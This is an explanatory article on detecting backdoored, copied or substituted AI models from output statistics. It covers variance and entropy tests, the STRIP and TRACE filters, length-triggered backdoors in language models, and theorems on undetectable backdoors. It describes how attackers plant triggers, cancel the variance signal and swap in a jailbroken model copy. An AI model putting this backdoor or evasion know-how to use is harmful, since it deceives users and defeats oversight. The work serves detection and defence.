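# Detecting backdoors, model theft and API substitution from output variance statistics

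## What output variance is and what it might reveal

Output variance is how widely an AI model's outputs spread across different inputs, slightly altered copies of one input, repeated answers to the same prompt, or repeated runs on different machines. Security researchers use it, along with related measures such as entropy, to find out whether somebody has tampered with a model, copied it or replaced it with another. This approach is appealing because most people who depend on a model cannot inspect it and can only examine its answers. Some kinds of tampering clearly change the statistics of those answers, but others have almost no effect on them.

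A model here is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data. An image classifier takes a picture and assigns a probability to each possible label. A large language model takes a text, the prompt, and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats, so one prompt can produce many different answers. Companies sell access to such models through an application programming interface (API), which accepts inputs from a customer's program and returns outputs. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how cloud platforms rent out models this way, typically for a fee per query, without revealing the models' architecture or parameters.

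### Four threats

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger, such as a pattern in an image or a phrase in a prompt. Suppose a carmaker pays a contractor to train a classifier for traffic signs, and the contractor trains it to read any stop sign with a small yellow square on it as a speed limit. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) gives two requirements for such an attack. The trigger must work with high probability, and the model must be about as accurate on clean inputs as one without a backdoor. The carmaker's acceptance test on ordinary photographs will therefore not reveal the backdoor. The carmaker needs a way to detect it without knowing what the trigger looks like.

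Data poisoning means tampering with training data to change what a model learns. It lets an attacker plant a backdoor without controlling the training itself. Guo and colleagues define the poisoning ratio as the number of poisoned samples divided by the total number of training samples. An attacker who adds 500 doctored images of stop signs to 49,500 unaltered images produces a poisoning ratio of 1%. Sometimes the attacker also writes the false labels. In a "clean-label" attack, the legitimate trainer labels the data, which makes the doctored images harder to spot. A trainer who wants to detect poisoning has one advantage over the carmaker, which is access to the suspect data.

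Model extraction means copying a model's behaviour by training another model on its answers. For language models this is usually called distillation, and developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper ones. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accused three Chinese laboratories of drawing over 16 million exchanges out of Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September it had counted seven campaigns. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) puts the one linked to Alibaba alone at 151 million exchanges. The American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made similar charges that month in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026). China's commerce ministry called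 the agencies' charges groundless, according to a Taiwanese news site (林, *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*, 2026).

A model's owner wants to notice copying while it happens, or to show afterwards that a rival's model is a copy. Many of the signals that the American agencies recommend looking for have little to do with a model's outputs. Examples include new accounts that immediately hit their maximum usage and subscriptions whose usage is out of proportion to their price.

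API substitution means serving a different model from the one the provider names, for some or all requests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists the likely replacements: a smaller model of the same family, a model of another family, a variant with extra training, or a quantised copy, which stores its weights at lower precision and so costs less to run. The provider may also be the victim. Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* describes how an intruder replaced a model the company hosted. For about 53 hours, customers whose requests reached the affected deployment got answers from a copy that almost never refused harmful requests. Of 100 such requests from JailbreakBench, the genuine model refused 98 and the copy refused 1, although scores on two capability benchmarks did not change.

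A wrapper is a service that passes requests to another company's model and presents the answers as its own or under another name. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports Anthropic's allegation that the Chinese company Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days and displayed the answers as those of its own model, Kimi. Moonshot declined to comment, 林 writes, and Anthropic does not know whether Moonshot had told its customers. One customer, an engineer at a large state-owned company, had given Kimi internal code and working access credentials, which went to Claude with the request.

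### Four kinds of variation

The meaning of output variance depends on what changes between the outputs a detector compares. A classifier's outputs vary across a thousand different photographs because the photographs show different things. If the inputs are instead a hundred copies of one photograph, each with some noise or another picture blended in, the variation shows how easily the prediction changes. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time because the software draws tokens at random. Even with that randomness turned off, two kinds of chip may produce different answers, because they add and round numbers in different orders and a tiny discrepancy can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen. This variation between machines isn't evidence of tampering, so any audit has to tolerate it.

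The law of total variance helps to keep these apart. Let X be the input and let Y be some number that the investigator computes from the output, for instance 1 if the model refuses a request and 0 if it answers. Then

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y|X)] + Var(E[Y|X])

where E stands for an average. The within-input term, E[Var(Y|X)], is the spread of repeated answers to one input, averaged over all inputs. The between-input term, Var(E[Y|X]), is the spread of the average answer from one input to the next.

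Suppose users send two prompts equally often, and a model refuses one 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time. Each prompt has a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the within-input term is 0.09. The two refusal rates are each 0.4 from their mean of 0.5, so the between-input term is 0.4² = 0.16 and the total is 0.25. If the model is replaced by one that refuses both prompts half the time, the within-input term rises to 0.25 and the between-input term falls to zero. The total is still 0.25, so an auditor who tracked only the total would miss the change, even though it affected both prompts.

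Altered copies and different machines enter through a further split of the variance at a given input. If Z stands for the alteration, or for the machine, then

Var(Y|X) = E[Var(Y|X,Z) | X] + Var(E[Y|X,Z] | X)

A filter for triggered inputs alters a suspicious input many times and measures how much the predictions vary, which is Var(E[Y|X,Z] | X) for that input. Unusually low variance is the warning sign, because a strong trigger keeps the prediction stable. Searches for poisoned data and backdoored models mostly use between-input variation, comparing values across many inputs. An API audit repeats its prompts and compares the answers to each with reference answers, which involves both the average answer and the within-input spread. Extraction fits the scheme least well because the victim's model does not change while it is being copied. Its owner has to monitor the spread of X, the incoming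 queries, or later compare a suspect model's answers with those of the original.

### Beyond plain variance

Even the right variance term can fail to distinguish two models, because variance reduces a whole distribution to one number. Suppose one model's output score is −1 or +1, with probability 1/2 each, and another's is −2, 0 or 2, with probabilities 1/8, 3/4 and 1/8. Both have mean 0. Their variances are also equal, at 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1 = 1 and 1/8 × 4 + 3/4 × 0 + 1/8 × 4 = 1. But the models share no output values, so a single draw is enough to tell them apart. Most working detectors therefore use more information about the distribution than its variance.

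Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability over the possible outputs. Its formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over all outputs. A classifier that gives each of four labels a probability of 1/4 has an entropy of 2 bits. One that puts 97% on a single label and 1% on each of the others has about 0.24 bits, and one that puts 100% on a single label has zero. Entropy depends only on probabilities, so it works for labels and words, for which variance has no natural meaning. Like variance, it can miss differences between models. The two models with equal variance also have nearly the same entropy, at 1 and about 1.06 bits.

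The covariance of two values, Cov(A,B) = E[(A − E[A])(B − E[B])], measures how they vary together. A covariance matrix holds this number for every pair of values, with each value's variance on the diagonal. If two activations, the intermediate numbers that a network computes on the way to its output, go from moving independently to rising and falling together, their covariance changes even though each may still have a variance of 1.

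A distance between distributions compares everything at once. Cai and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD²(P,Q) = E[k(x,x′)] + E[k(y,y′)] − 2E[k(x,y)]

Here x and x′ are independent draws from P, y and y′ are independent draws from Q, and k scores how similar two outputs are. For text, Cai and colleagues count the positions at which two answers have the same token. If an output is a single value, k is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and the distance between the two models with equal variance is 1/2 + 19/32 − 0, or about 1.09. Identical distributions would give 0. The auditor then uses the distance in a two-sample test, which judges whether two sets of samples come from the same distribution. One such test shuffles the two sets together many times, recomputes the distance after each shuffle, and reports a difference if the real distance exceeds nearly all the shuffled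 ones.

An investigator's access to the model determines what they can calculate. With black-box access, the investigator sees only answers and has to estimate every probability by repeating the query many times. With grey-box access, the answers come with some probabilities or intermediate data, and with white-box access, the investigator can inspect the weights and activations. The carmaker in the example may well have white-box access. API customers rarely do, and the data they get varies by provider. When Cai and colleagues compared services in March 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens, and Anthropic returned none.

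### Measuring a detector

Every detector makes two kinds of error, and a single accuracy figure hides the balance between them. Imagine a detector that gives a suspicion score to 100 clean models and 100 backdoored ones:

| Suspicion score | Clean models | Backdoored models |
|---|---|---|
| High | 5 | 80 |
| Medium | 15 | 15 |
| Low | 80 | 5 |

The false-positive rate is the share of clean cases that the detector wrongly flags. Power is the probability that it flags a real change of a stated size. If the investigator flags only high scores, the false-positive rate is 5% and the power is 80%. Flagging medium scores as well raises the power to 95% but also raises the false-positive rate to 20%. AUROC summarises all such thresholds in one number, the probability that a random bad case scores above a random good one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is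 perfect ranking; in this example it is about 0.93. Real collections usually contain fewer bad cases than good ones, so a flagged case is less likely to be bad than it would be in an evenly split collection.

A test's power means little without the size of the change it is meant to detect. *API-TAIL* (2026), which presents a method for auditing APIs from returned text, reports a false-positive rate of at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest endpoints. When a provider sends a tenth of its requests to a substitute model, the method reaches a power of at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 substitution settings, using 200 requests.

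### Local and global anomalies

A local anomaly changes a model's behaviour only on a small set of inputs, such as those that contain a trigger, while a global anomaly changes the output distribution on most ordinary inputs. Backdoors should be local, because an attacker who wants to pass the buyer's tests has good reason not to change behaviour on ordinary inputs. This makes them hard to detect from overall averages, which a rare trigger barely moves.

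The effect of substitution should be global. A different model has different weights, so any prompt may expose it, though perhaps only slightly if the two models are closely related. Suppose a provider sends a randomly chosen fraction ρ of its requests to the substitute. If P is the claimed model's distribution of answers to a prompt and Q is the substitute's, customers see the mixture (1 − ρ)P + ρQ. Reducing ρ shrinks the difference from P proportionally but does not confine it to a few special prompts. Copying should have a similarly broad effect, since a model that learned from millions of another model's answers should resemble it on a wide range of questions.

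A global anomaly still doesn't prove fraud. Providers often put hidden instructions before a customer's text, and *AgentProv* (2026) reports that these instructions alone caused text-based tests to wrongly flag honest providers for substitution. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes between evidence that an endpoint behaves differently from the official one and evidence that it is running a particular other model.

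We therefore tentatively expect backdoors to show up on particular inputs, and substitution and copying across inputs generally. The intrusion at Prime Intellect makes this less certain. The intruder replaced the whole model, and the change was plain in the model's refusals of harmful requests, but two capability benchmarks did not detect it.

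## Why a rare trigger hardly changes a model's overall variance

A rare trigger hardly changes a model's overall variance, even if the backdoor completely changes the answers to triggered inputs.

Suppose an investigator feeds a model many inputs and records a number Y for each, such as the score for one label. Ordinary inputs give values of Y with mean 0 and variance s². A share e of the inputs contains the trigger, and for these the mean is d and the variance is t². The law of total variance applies, with the presence of the trigger as the condition. The average variance within the two groups is (1 − e)s² + e·t². The group mean is d with probability e and 0 otherwise, so its variance is e·d² − (e·d)² = e(1 − e)d². The total is therefore

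Var(Y) = (1 − e)s² + e·t² + e(1 − e)d²

Suppose a trigger occurs in one input in 10,000, with s = 1, t = 0 and d = 3. The backdoor has a large effect on each triggered input, shifting the output by three standard deviations and holding it there. But the overall variance is about 0.9999 + 0 + 0.0009 = 1.0008, an increase of only 0.08%.

A variance estimated from n roughly normal outputs has a standard error of about s²√(2/n). A rise of 0.0008 equals two standard errors when √(2/n) is 0.0004, which takes 12.5 million samples. Even then, an investigator who flags anything above two standard errors would catch the change only about half the time. This assumes the investigator already knows the clean model's variance. If they have to estimate it, they need about 25 million samples from each model. The mean is even less useful because it moves by only e·d = 0.0003, which takes about 44 million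 samples to detect at two standard errors.

It takes far fewer inputs merely to include the trigger in the sample. The chance that n random inputs all miss it is (1 − e)ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about 30,000. The gap between the two numbers widens as the trigger gets rarer, because one grows with 1/e² and the other with 1/e:

| Share of inputs with the trigger | Rise in variance | Samples to see the rise at two standard errors | Inputs for a 95% chance of including the trigger |
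|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7.9% | 1,300 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% | 125,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.08% | 12.5 million | 30,000 |

An investigator whose sample includes a triggered input may still not notice it. About one normal output in 740 lies more than three standard deviations above the mean, so 30,000 random inputs would produce about 40 normal outputs above 3 and about three triggered ones at 3. To tell them apart, the investigator needs another clue, such as the right answer for each input. A stop sign with the wrong label will then stand out whatever its score.

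The attacker may even cancel the effect on variance. The change in variance is e[t² − s² + (1 − e)d²], which is zero when d² = (s² − t²)/(1 − e). In the example, a shift of one standard deviation instead of three would add nearly as much variance as the constant output removes, leaving a difference of one part in 100 million.

This assumes that the trigger occurs in the tests. An attacker can make the share e zero by picking a trigger so strange that no test input contains it, such as the yellow square on the carmaker's stop signs. No statistic of the test outputs can then reveal the backdoor, unless planting it also changed the model's answers to ordinary inputs. The effect of a substitute model is similarly diluted when it receives few of an API's requests.

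### Limits of black-box evaluation

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, derives lower bounds on error that hold for every way of analysing a model's answers, including any statistic that might do better than variance. The bounds apply to a model with a hidden context, such as snow for a self-driving car. The context is present in at most a share e of test inputs but in at least a share r of the inputs the model receives in use.

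Srivastava makes strong assumptions about this model. Its outputs have exactly the same distribution as a safe model's unless the hidden context is present. When it is, the two models' outputs never coincide, so a single input with that context would expose the unsafe model. The evaluator sees only outputs, has no sample of inputs from real use, and must estimate the model's average loss in use, on a scale from 0 to 1. L is the difference between the average loss with the context and without it.

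If a passive evaluator draws m test inputs at random, the probability that none of them has the hidden context is at least (1 − e)ᵐ. In that case, the answers fit a safe model and an unsafe one equally well, although the two models' losses in use differ by at least rL. Srivastava proves that any estimate of that loss has an expected error of at least (rL/4)(1 − e)ᵐ for one of the two models.

Suppose a car always fails in snow and never otherwise, and that it snows on one test drive in 10,000 but on half of one owner's trips. The owner's true failure rate is 50%, while a safe car's would be zero. After 1,000 random test drives, the bound on the error is 0.125 × 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 11 percentage points. After 30,000 drives, it is about 0.6 points.

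An adaptive evaluator chooses each input based on earlier answers. To show that this need not help, Srivastava scatters the trigger at random over all possible inputs, so that every query has the same probability e of hitting it. The chance of any hit in m queries is then at most m·e, and the worst-case error is at least (eL/4)(1 − m·e). With the numbers above and 1,000 queries, this bound is about 0.002 percentage points. It is small because the trigger is as rare in use as in testing, so there is little risk to overlook.

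Srivastava's result that a large risk can be hidden from an adaptive evaluator relies on cryptography. Whoever supplies the inputs once the model is in use holds a secret key for making triggered inputs, and an evaluator without the key can't make them in any feasible time. The result fails if the evaluator can run the function behind the trigger on inputs they choose, since they could then make triggered inputs without the key.

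Real triggers may have more structure than a random scatter, which an adaptive search can use. How much this helps depends on details that output distributions do not capture. In *What Response Marginals Miss*, Hwang and Seok (2026) built two families of backdoored classifiers. Every candidate trigger works equally well in both, and each query returns the same mix of labels when averaged over the family. Yet with 48 possible classifiers, the best strategy always finds a working trigger within 5 queries in one family and may need 15 in the other. The families differ in which classifiers return which wrong labels, and this determines how quickly the answers rule classifiers out.

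An evaluator with white-box access can estimate how often the hidden context occurs without seeing any harmful output. Srivastava considers a probe, a program that uses the model's internal state to predict whether the context is present. Suppose a probe flags 90% of inputs with the context and 5% of those without it. If it flags 5.85% of all inputs, the true share p of inputs with the context satisfies 0.9p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.0585, so p is 1%. The accuracy of this estimate depends on the number of inputs and the quality of the probe.

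But the evaluator now needs a sample of inputs from real use and the probe's error rates, which are hard to measure for an unknown trigger. Small mistakes in those rates matter more as the trigger gets rarer. At p = 1/10,000 the probe would flag 5.0085% of inputs, so an error of a tenth of a percentage point in the 5% figure would be more than ten times the 0.0085-point difference the evaluator is trying to detect. Srivastava also gives a formula for the number of samples needed to estimate the loss itself, but the exact figure is unreliable because the formula relies on a correction for probe errors that is generally biased when the probe is imperfect.

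### Undetectable backdoors

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that in some cases no efficient algorithm can find a backdoor from a model's weights without coming across the trigger. An efficient algorithm is one whose running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company can later sell applicants a small change to their details, such as the last digits of the requested amount, that guarantees approval.

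Their guarantee for black-box access covers any classifier. It assumes only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert, and which underlie much of cryptography. Without the attacker's secret key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the backdoored classifier and the original differ. This rules out detection by output statistics. If a test of variance, entropy or distance between distributions flagged the backdoored classifier noticeably more often than the original, it would be an efficient way to tell them apart. The guarantee does not apply to someone who can read the model's parameters, who may notice the extra component that checks for the attacker's signature.

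Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a stronger white-box guarantee, but only for two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer of random weights. For these models, no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from a clean one, even with all the weights and the training data. The proofs assume that certain lattice problems, or a statistical problem called sparse PCA, are computationally hard. The attacker can follow the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers, so a client who verifies everything else about the training would still miss the backdoor.

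An undetectable backdoor is not necessarily powerful, though. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out that in the lattice-based version, someone without the key can efficiently find better ways to fool the model than the key provides.

In the sparse PCA problem, an investigator receives a collection of random vectors and must decide whether they have variance 1 in every direction or slightly more in one unknown direction that involves only a few of the entries. An investigator who knew the direction could measure the variance along it. Without that knowledge, there are too many possibilities to check. A vector with 512 entries, for example, has about 2 × 10³⁸ possible sets of 22 entries. Researchers believe that if the extra variance is small enough, no efficient algorithm does much better than guessing.

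*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends the white-box guarantee to trained image classifiers, including convolutional networks and vision transformers, as long as their final layers are fully connected. It proves that telling the backdoored model from a clean reference model is at least as hard as sparse PCA.

The reference model is a copy of the original classifier with random noise added to some of its weights. Choudhary and colleagues argue that any sound detector has to accept this copy, because the noise hardly affects its predictions. In their experiments, the copy and the original gave the same prediction for between 97.17% and 99.97% of inputs, depending on the network and dataset. But the theorem does not rule out rejecting every model that contains such noise, if a defender can recognise it, or comparing the weights with a trusted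 original.

The guarantee is also asymptotic. Choudhary and colleagues define a detector's advantage as the gap between its power and its false-positive rate, and prove that this gap tends to zero as the layers get wider. They don't show how fast it shrinks, so it is unclear how small it is for a network of a particular size. At the sizes they tested, the backdoor sometimes clearly lowered accuracy on clean images. One convolutional network's accuracy on house numbers fell from 94.3% to 85.2%, while the noisy reference copy stayed at 94.3%. A buyer who knew what accuracy to expect would notice that drop. The vision transformers lost at most 1.4 percentage points, which is much easier to overlook.

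Choudhary and colleagues also ran three published detectors on nine combinations of network and dataset, and found an average advantage of 0.12. This is weak evidence either way, because they tested only ten pairs of models per combination and ignored the sign of the gap, so guessing would also score above zero. A detector that flagged 30% of models at random would average about 0.16. One of the three detectors reached 0.5 on two combinations but scored 0 or 0.1 on others.

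In 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues constructed backdoors that nobody can reliably detect from the weights, even with unlimited computing power. Their proof requires a network whose first layer is random and stays fixed during training. The backdoor is also unusual, because it lets the attacker find very different inputs that produce almost identical outputs. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) deals with modern networks but lacks a full proof of white-box undetectability. Such a proof would probably need a mathematical description of how trained weights are distributed, which nobody has.

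### Judging an input instead of a model

The theorems about undetectable backdoors concern a defender who must decide whether a model has a backdoor. A defender who monitors the model in use can instead check whether a particular input contains a trigger. Dilution is not a problem for this check, because the defender already has the suspicious input. Filters such as STRIP do this by testing altered copies of the input.

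Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, analyse this situation as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a function f that answers 0 or 1.
2. Chance picks a trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f*, which must differ from f on the trigger but on no more than a share e of all inputs.
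4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, along with a complete description of the function, and has to say which pair it is.

If the attacker could choose the trigger before choosing f, the defender could only guess. The attacker could pick an f that answers 1 on the trigger and 0 on every other input, and an f* that answers 1 on some other input and 0 everywhere else. In either case, the defender would almost always see a function that answers 1 on a single input, together with a different input on which it answers 0.

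With a random trigger, the outcome depends on how flexible the class of possible functions is. The usual measure is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing power can win almost every time if, and only if, e is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. A rarer trigger is therefore easier to catch at runtime, although harder to find in advance.

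The defender learns a new function from the given function's answers on a random sample of inputs. If e, the fraction of inputs on which the attacker changed the answer, is small, the sample probably contains none of those inputs. The new function should then answer the suspicious input as the clean f would, so a different answer from the given function points to a backdoor. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. For e = 1/10,000, each sample would contain about 2,000 inputs, and with a VC dimension of 10 the defender would lose only about 1.5% of games. But a large neural network can have a VC dimension in the millions, and the guarantee would then require a trigger far rarer than one in a million.

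The general strategy also takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient defence exists for any class of functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently, but that none exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which includes deliberately scrambled programs. The second result assumes one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, a method of scrambling programs so that nobody can tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that behave identically.

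Some defences need no learning. A decision tree produces its output by following a series of yes-or-no questions to an endpoint. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to count the questions the suspicious input passed through. A change that affects very few inputs usually requires a very deep endpoint, which few random inputs reach.

Rarity still causes trouble at runtime because false alarms can far outnumber triggered inputs. If one input in 10,000 contains the trigger, a filter with a 1% false-positive rate raises about 100 false alarms for every triggered input.

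### Ordinary backdoors

The impossibility theorems prove that a sufficiently careful attacker can evade detection under certain conditions, but most attackers may not be that careful. Srivastava notes that the bounds do not show that typical trained models have such hidden contexts. The bounds also assume that the unsafe model behaves exactly like a safe one whenever the context is absent. An attacker who plants a backdoor by poisoning data cannot directly ensure this, because training on the poisoned samples may also change the model's other answers and its activations. Goldwasser and colleagues think that backdoors planted this way would probably be detectable, since existing methods can find traces of data poisoning in a model's internal representations.

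Ordinary triggers may also be easier to find than the ones in the theorems. Hwang and Seok cite evidence that patterns different from the planted trigger can activate the same backdoor. The defender can then search for any of several patterns, and a larger share of inputs may set off the backdoor than the attacker intended.

Defenders also sometimes have more information than the theorems assume. Choudhary and colleagues exclude defences that operate during training, such as screening the data for poisoned samples. Christiano and colleagues use scrambled programs for their impossibility result, but someone with the secret key the attacker used to build the function could easily detect the trigger.

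The positive results also have limits. The guarantee for random triggers does not carry over directly to runtime filters, because a real attacker usually chooses the trigger. A detector that catches every backdoor in a collection of ordinary attacks may still miss one designed to be undetectable.

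## Recognising a triggered input by outputs that vary too little

Most attackers want a trigger that works on any input. If a yellow square makes a model classify every stop sign as a speed limit sign, in rain or sun and from any angle, the wrong prediction should also persist when a defender deliberately alters the image. Such alterations often change the prediction for an ordinary photograph. A defender can therefore apply them to a suspicious input and treat an output that hardly varies as a warning sign.

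This relies on two assumptions, either of which can fail: that the alteration is strong enough to disturb the answer to a clean input, and that it leaves the trigger working.

### Blending images together

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, turned the idea into a filter for image classifiers. It handles each incoming image in five steps:

1. Make N copies of the image.
2. Blend each copy with a clean image, picked at random from a small trusted set.
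3. Run the blended copies through the classifier and compute the entropy Hₙ of each prediction.
4. Average the entropies: H = (1/N) Σ Hₙ.
5. Flag the image if H is at or below a threshold.

Gao and colleagues trained a classifier to label any handwritten digit with a small square in the corner as a 7. Its predictions varied when they blended a clean 8 with other digits, but after they added the square to the same 8 and repeated the blending, it predicted 7 every time.

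The confident four-label prediction from the earlier example, (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01), has about 0.24 bits of entropy, while (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) has about 1.85. If the copies of a triggered image produce predictions like the first, and the copies of a clean image produce predictions like the second, any entropy threshold between 0.24 and 1.85 bits separates the two images.

The average entropy measures how uncertain the classifier's prediction is for each copy, not how much the predictions differ between copies. In the earlier split of the variance at a given input, it corresponds to E[Var(Y|X,Z) | X], not Var(E[Y|X,Z] | X). Suppose a classifier gives four copies four different labels, each with probability 1. The average entropy is zero, so STRIP would flag the image even though no two predictions agree. The entropy of the average prediction, by contrast, would be 2 bits. STRIP's version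 works in practice because a classifier's prediction for a blend of two pictures is usually uncertain.

The defender has no triggered images to learn from, so the threshold has to come from clean ones. Gao and colleagues fit a normal distribution to the entropies of clean images and set the threshold so that the fraction of the distribution below it equals the desired false-positive rate. For one network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the clean entropies had a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30. A false-positive rate of 1% puts the threshold about 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, at roughly 0.27, and Gao and colleagues used 0.28. The mean for a network that read digits was only about 0.2, so a threshold set for one model may be useless for another. The normal distribution also works poorly for very low false-positive rates. For the digit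 network, a target of 0.05% produced a negative threshold, which would flag nothing because entropy cannot be negative.

Gao and colleagues tested five combinations of trigger and dataset, each with 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images and 100 blended copies per image. At a false-positive rate of 1%, STRIP caught every triggered image in four of the five tests. In the fifth, which used the square trigger on the digits, it missed 1.85%, although the paper's text gives a figure below 1% for every case. Allowing 3% false positives reduced the misses to 0.75%. Missing none of 2,000 images is still consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 0.15%. The networks were tiny, with at most about 310,000 parameters.

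Making the trigger faint or large did little to reduce detection. With a trigger that was 90% transparent, STRIP missed 0.1% of triggered images at a false-positive rate of 0.5%. Some misses are harmless because the image no longer produces the attacker's label. Gao and colleagues found that this was true of most triggered images that passed the filter on a shallower network.

STRIP needs the probability of every label, so it is a grey-box method in the terms used here, although Gao and colleagues call it black-box. It also needs extra predictions for each input. For one traffic-sign classifier, ten copies per image were enough, and these added about 6.1 milliseconds to a prediction that took 4.6 milliseconds.

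### Triggers that depend on context or length

A trigger that works only in certain contexts may stop working when the defender alters the input. Gao and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with a trigger meant to make it label images from seven of the ten classes as "horse". The trigger succeeded on 98.2% of those images, but on only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. Blending another picture into a triggered image of a cat can obscure the cat, which the trigger depends on. The entropy distributions of clean and triggered images were still visibly different, so a defender with some triggered examples could probably have used the difference. Gao and colleagues concluded that STRIP appears ineffective without such examples.

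Alterations can also set off a backdoor by accident. Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026), in *MetaBackdoor*, trained language models whose trigger is the length of the input. One version of Google's Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters misbehaves whenever the input has at least 90 tokens, whatever the text says. To test STRIP on it, they mixed each input with unrelated clean passages of about 60 tokens, made 15 such copies, and measured the entropy of the first token of the answer. They did the same with a clean model and averaged over 50 inputs in each length range:

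| Input length in tokens | Entropy, clean model | Entropy, backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| 25–34 | 0.98 | 1.04 |
| 35–44 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| 45–54 | 0.87 | 0.42 |
| 55–64 | 0.84 | 0.12 |
| 65–70 | 0.79 | 0.01 |

None of the longest inputs had reached 90 tokens, so none contained the trigger. The passages STRIP added activated the backdoor by pushing a 65-token input to about 125 tokens. The resulting difference between the models can expose the backdoored one, at least to someone who has a clean model for comparison, but the test can't tell a triggered input from a clean one. It may not even expose the model if the defender follows STRIP's usual procedure and sets the threshold with clean inputs to the suspect model. If those inputs have 65 to 70 tokens, their entropy is already close to zero, so triggered inputs have no room to score lower.

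Wen and colleagues also built backdoors that activate only at one exact length or within a narrow range of lengths. They expect STRIP to do worse on these but did not measure it. If the trigger is a length of exactly 90 tokens, STRIP's alteration would bring the input to about 150 tokens, and the backdoor would not activate during the check. A defender who suspects such a trigger can write versions of the same request at several lengths and look for a sudden change in the answers. This test is sensible, but it requires guessing the kind of trigger.

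The clean model's entropy also fell as the inputs got longer, from 0.98 to 0.79. A threshold chosen with short inputs could therefore flag too many long ones, even if the model is clean.

Attackers who know about the entropy statistic can train a model so that its entropy distributions for clean and triggered inputs overlap. A defender with white-box access can still look for traces of the backdoor in the model's activations.

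### Objects that appear or vanish

An object detector draws boxes around objects in a picture and gives each box a label and a confidence score. A backdoor can make it detect a person who isn't there or miss one who is. Low variance in the confidence score can reveal the false detection but not the missed person, because the detector gives no score to an object it misses.

*Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter called TRACE that alters the input image in two ways. The first is to blend in faint images of other backgrounds. Object detectors often rely on context, such as a road around a car, so their confidence in a real object tends to change with the background. Their confidence in a trigger that they have learned to label as a person changes less. In one example, it had a variance of only 0.008 across 50 backgrounds.

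A detector's output varies just as little for some clean objects. Stop signs have a standard shape and colour, and detectors recognise them confidently almost anywhere. TRACE compares each object with a reference picture of its class and ignores close matches, so that a genuine stop sign does not count as a trigger.

The second alteration uses this steadiness. TRACE pastes a small picture of a stop sign at many positions in the image and records what the detector reports. In a clean image, the detector recognises the sign with high confidence wherever it is. Near a trigger that hides objects, the confidence drops sharply. Covering the trigger with the sign restores the confidence and may also make the hidden objects reappear. At each position, TRACE computes a number that reflects abrupt changes in confidence and newly detected objects, and these numbers vary more when the image contains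 a trigger than when it is clean.

Let V_b be the lowest variance of any remaining object's confidence across the backgrounds, and V_s the variance of the second set of numbers across positions of the stop sign. The score is

S = σ(V_s) − σ(V_b), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

A high score suggests a trigger of either kind. Since σ always increases with t, a threshold of zero flags every image whose V_s exceeds V_b. Zhang and colleagues normally use a different threshold, chosen from experience. The filter needs confidence scores but no weights, training data or triggered examples.

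They tested it on 42 backdoored models, covering seven attacks and six combinations of detector and dataset. The average AUROC for a combination ranged from 0.82 to 0.91, and the mean of the six averages is about 0.87, slightly lower than the 0.897 in the paper's text. STRIP's averages on the same tests were only 0.53 to 0.57, little better than guessing. One likely reason is that STRIP alters the whole image in the same way, without distinguishing objects from background.

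TRACE's lowest score for a single model was 0.75, on an attack whose trigger was a combination of ordinary objects, such as a person and an umbrella. This trigger contains no unusual patch for the detector to treat as an object.

### Language models that lock onto a sentence

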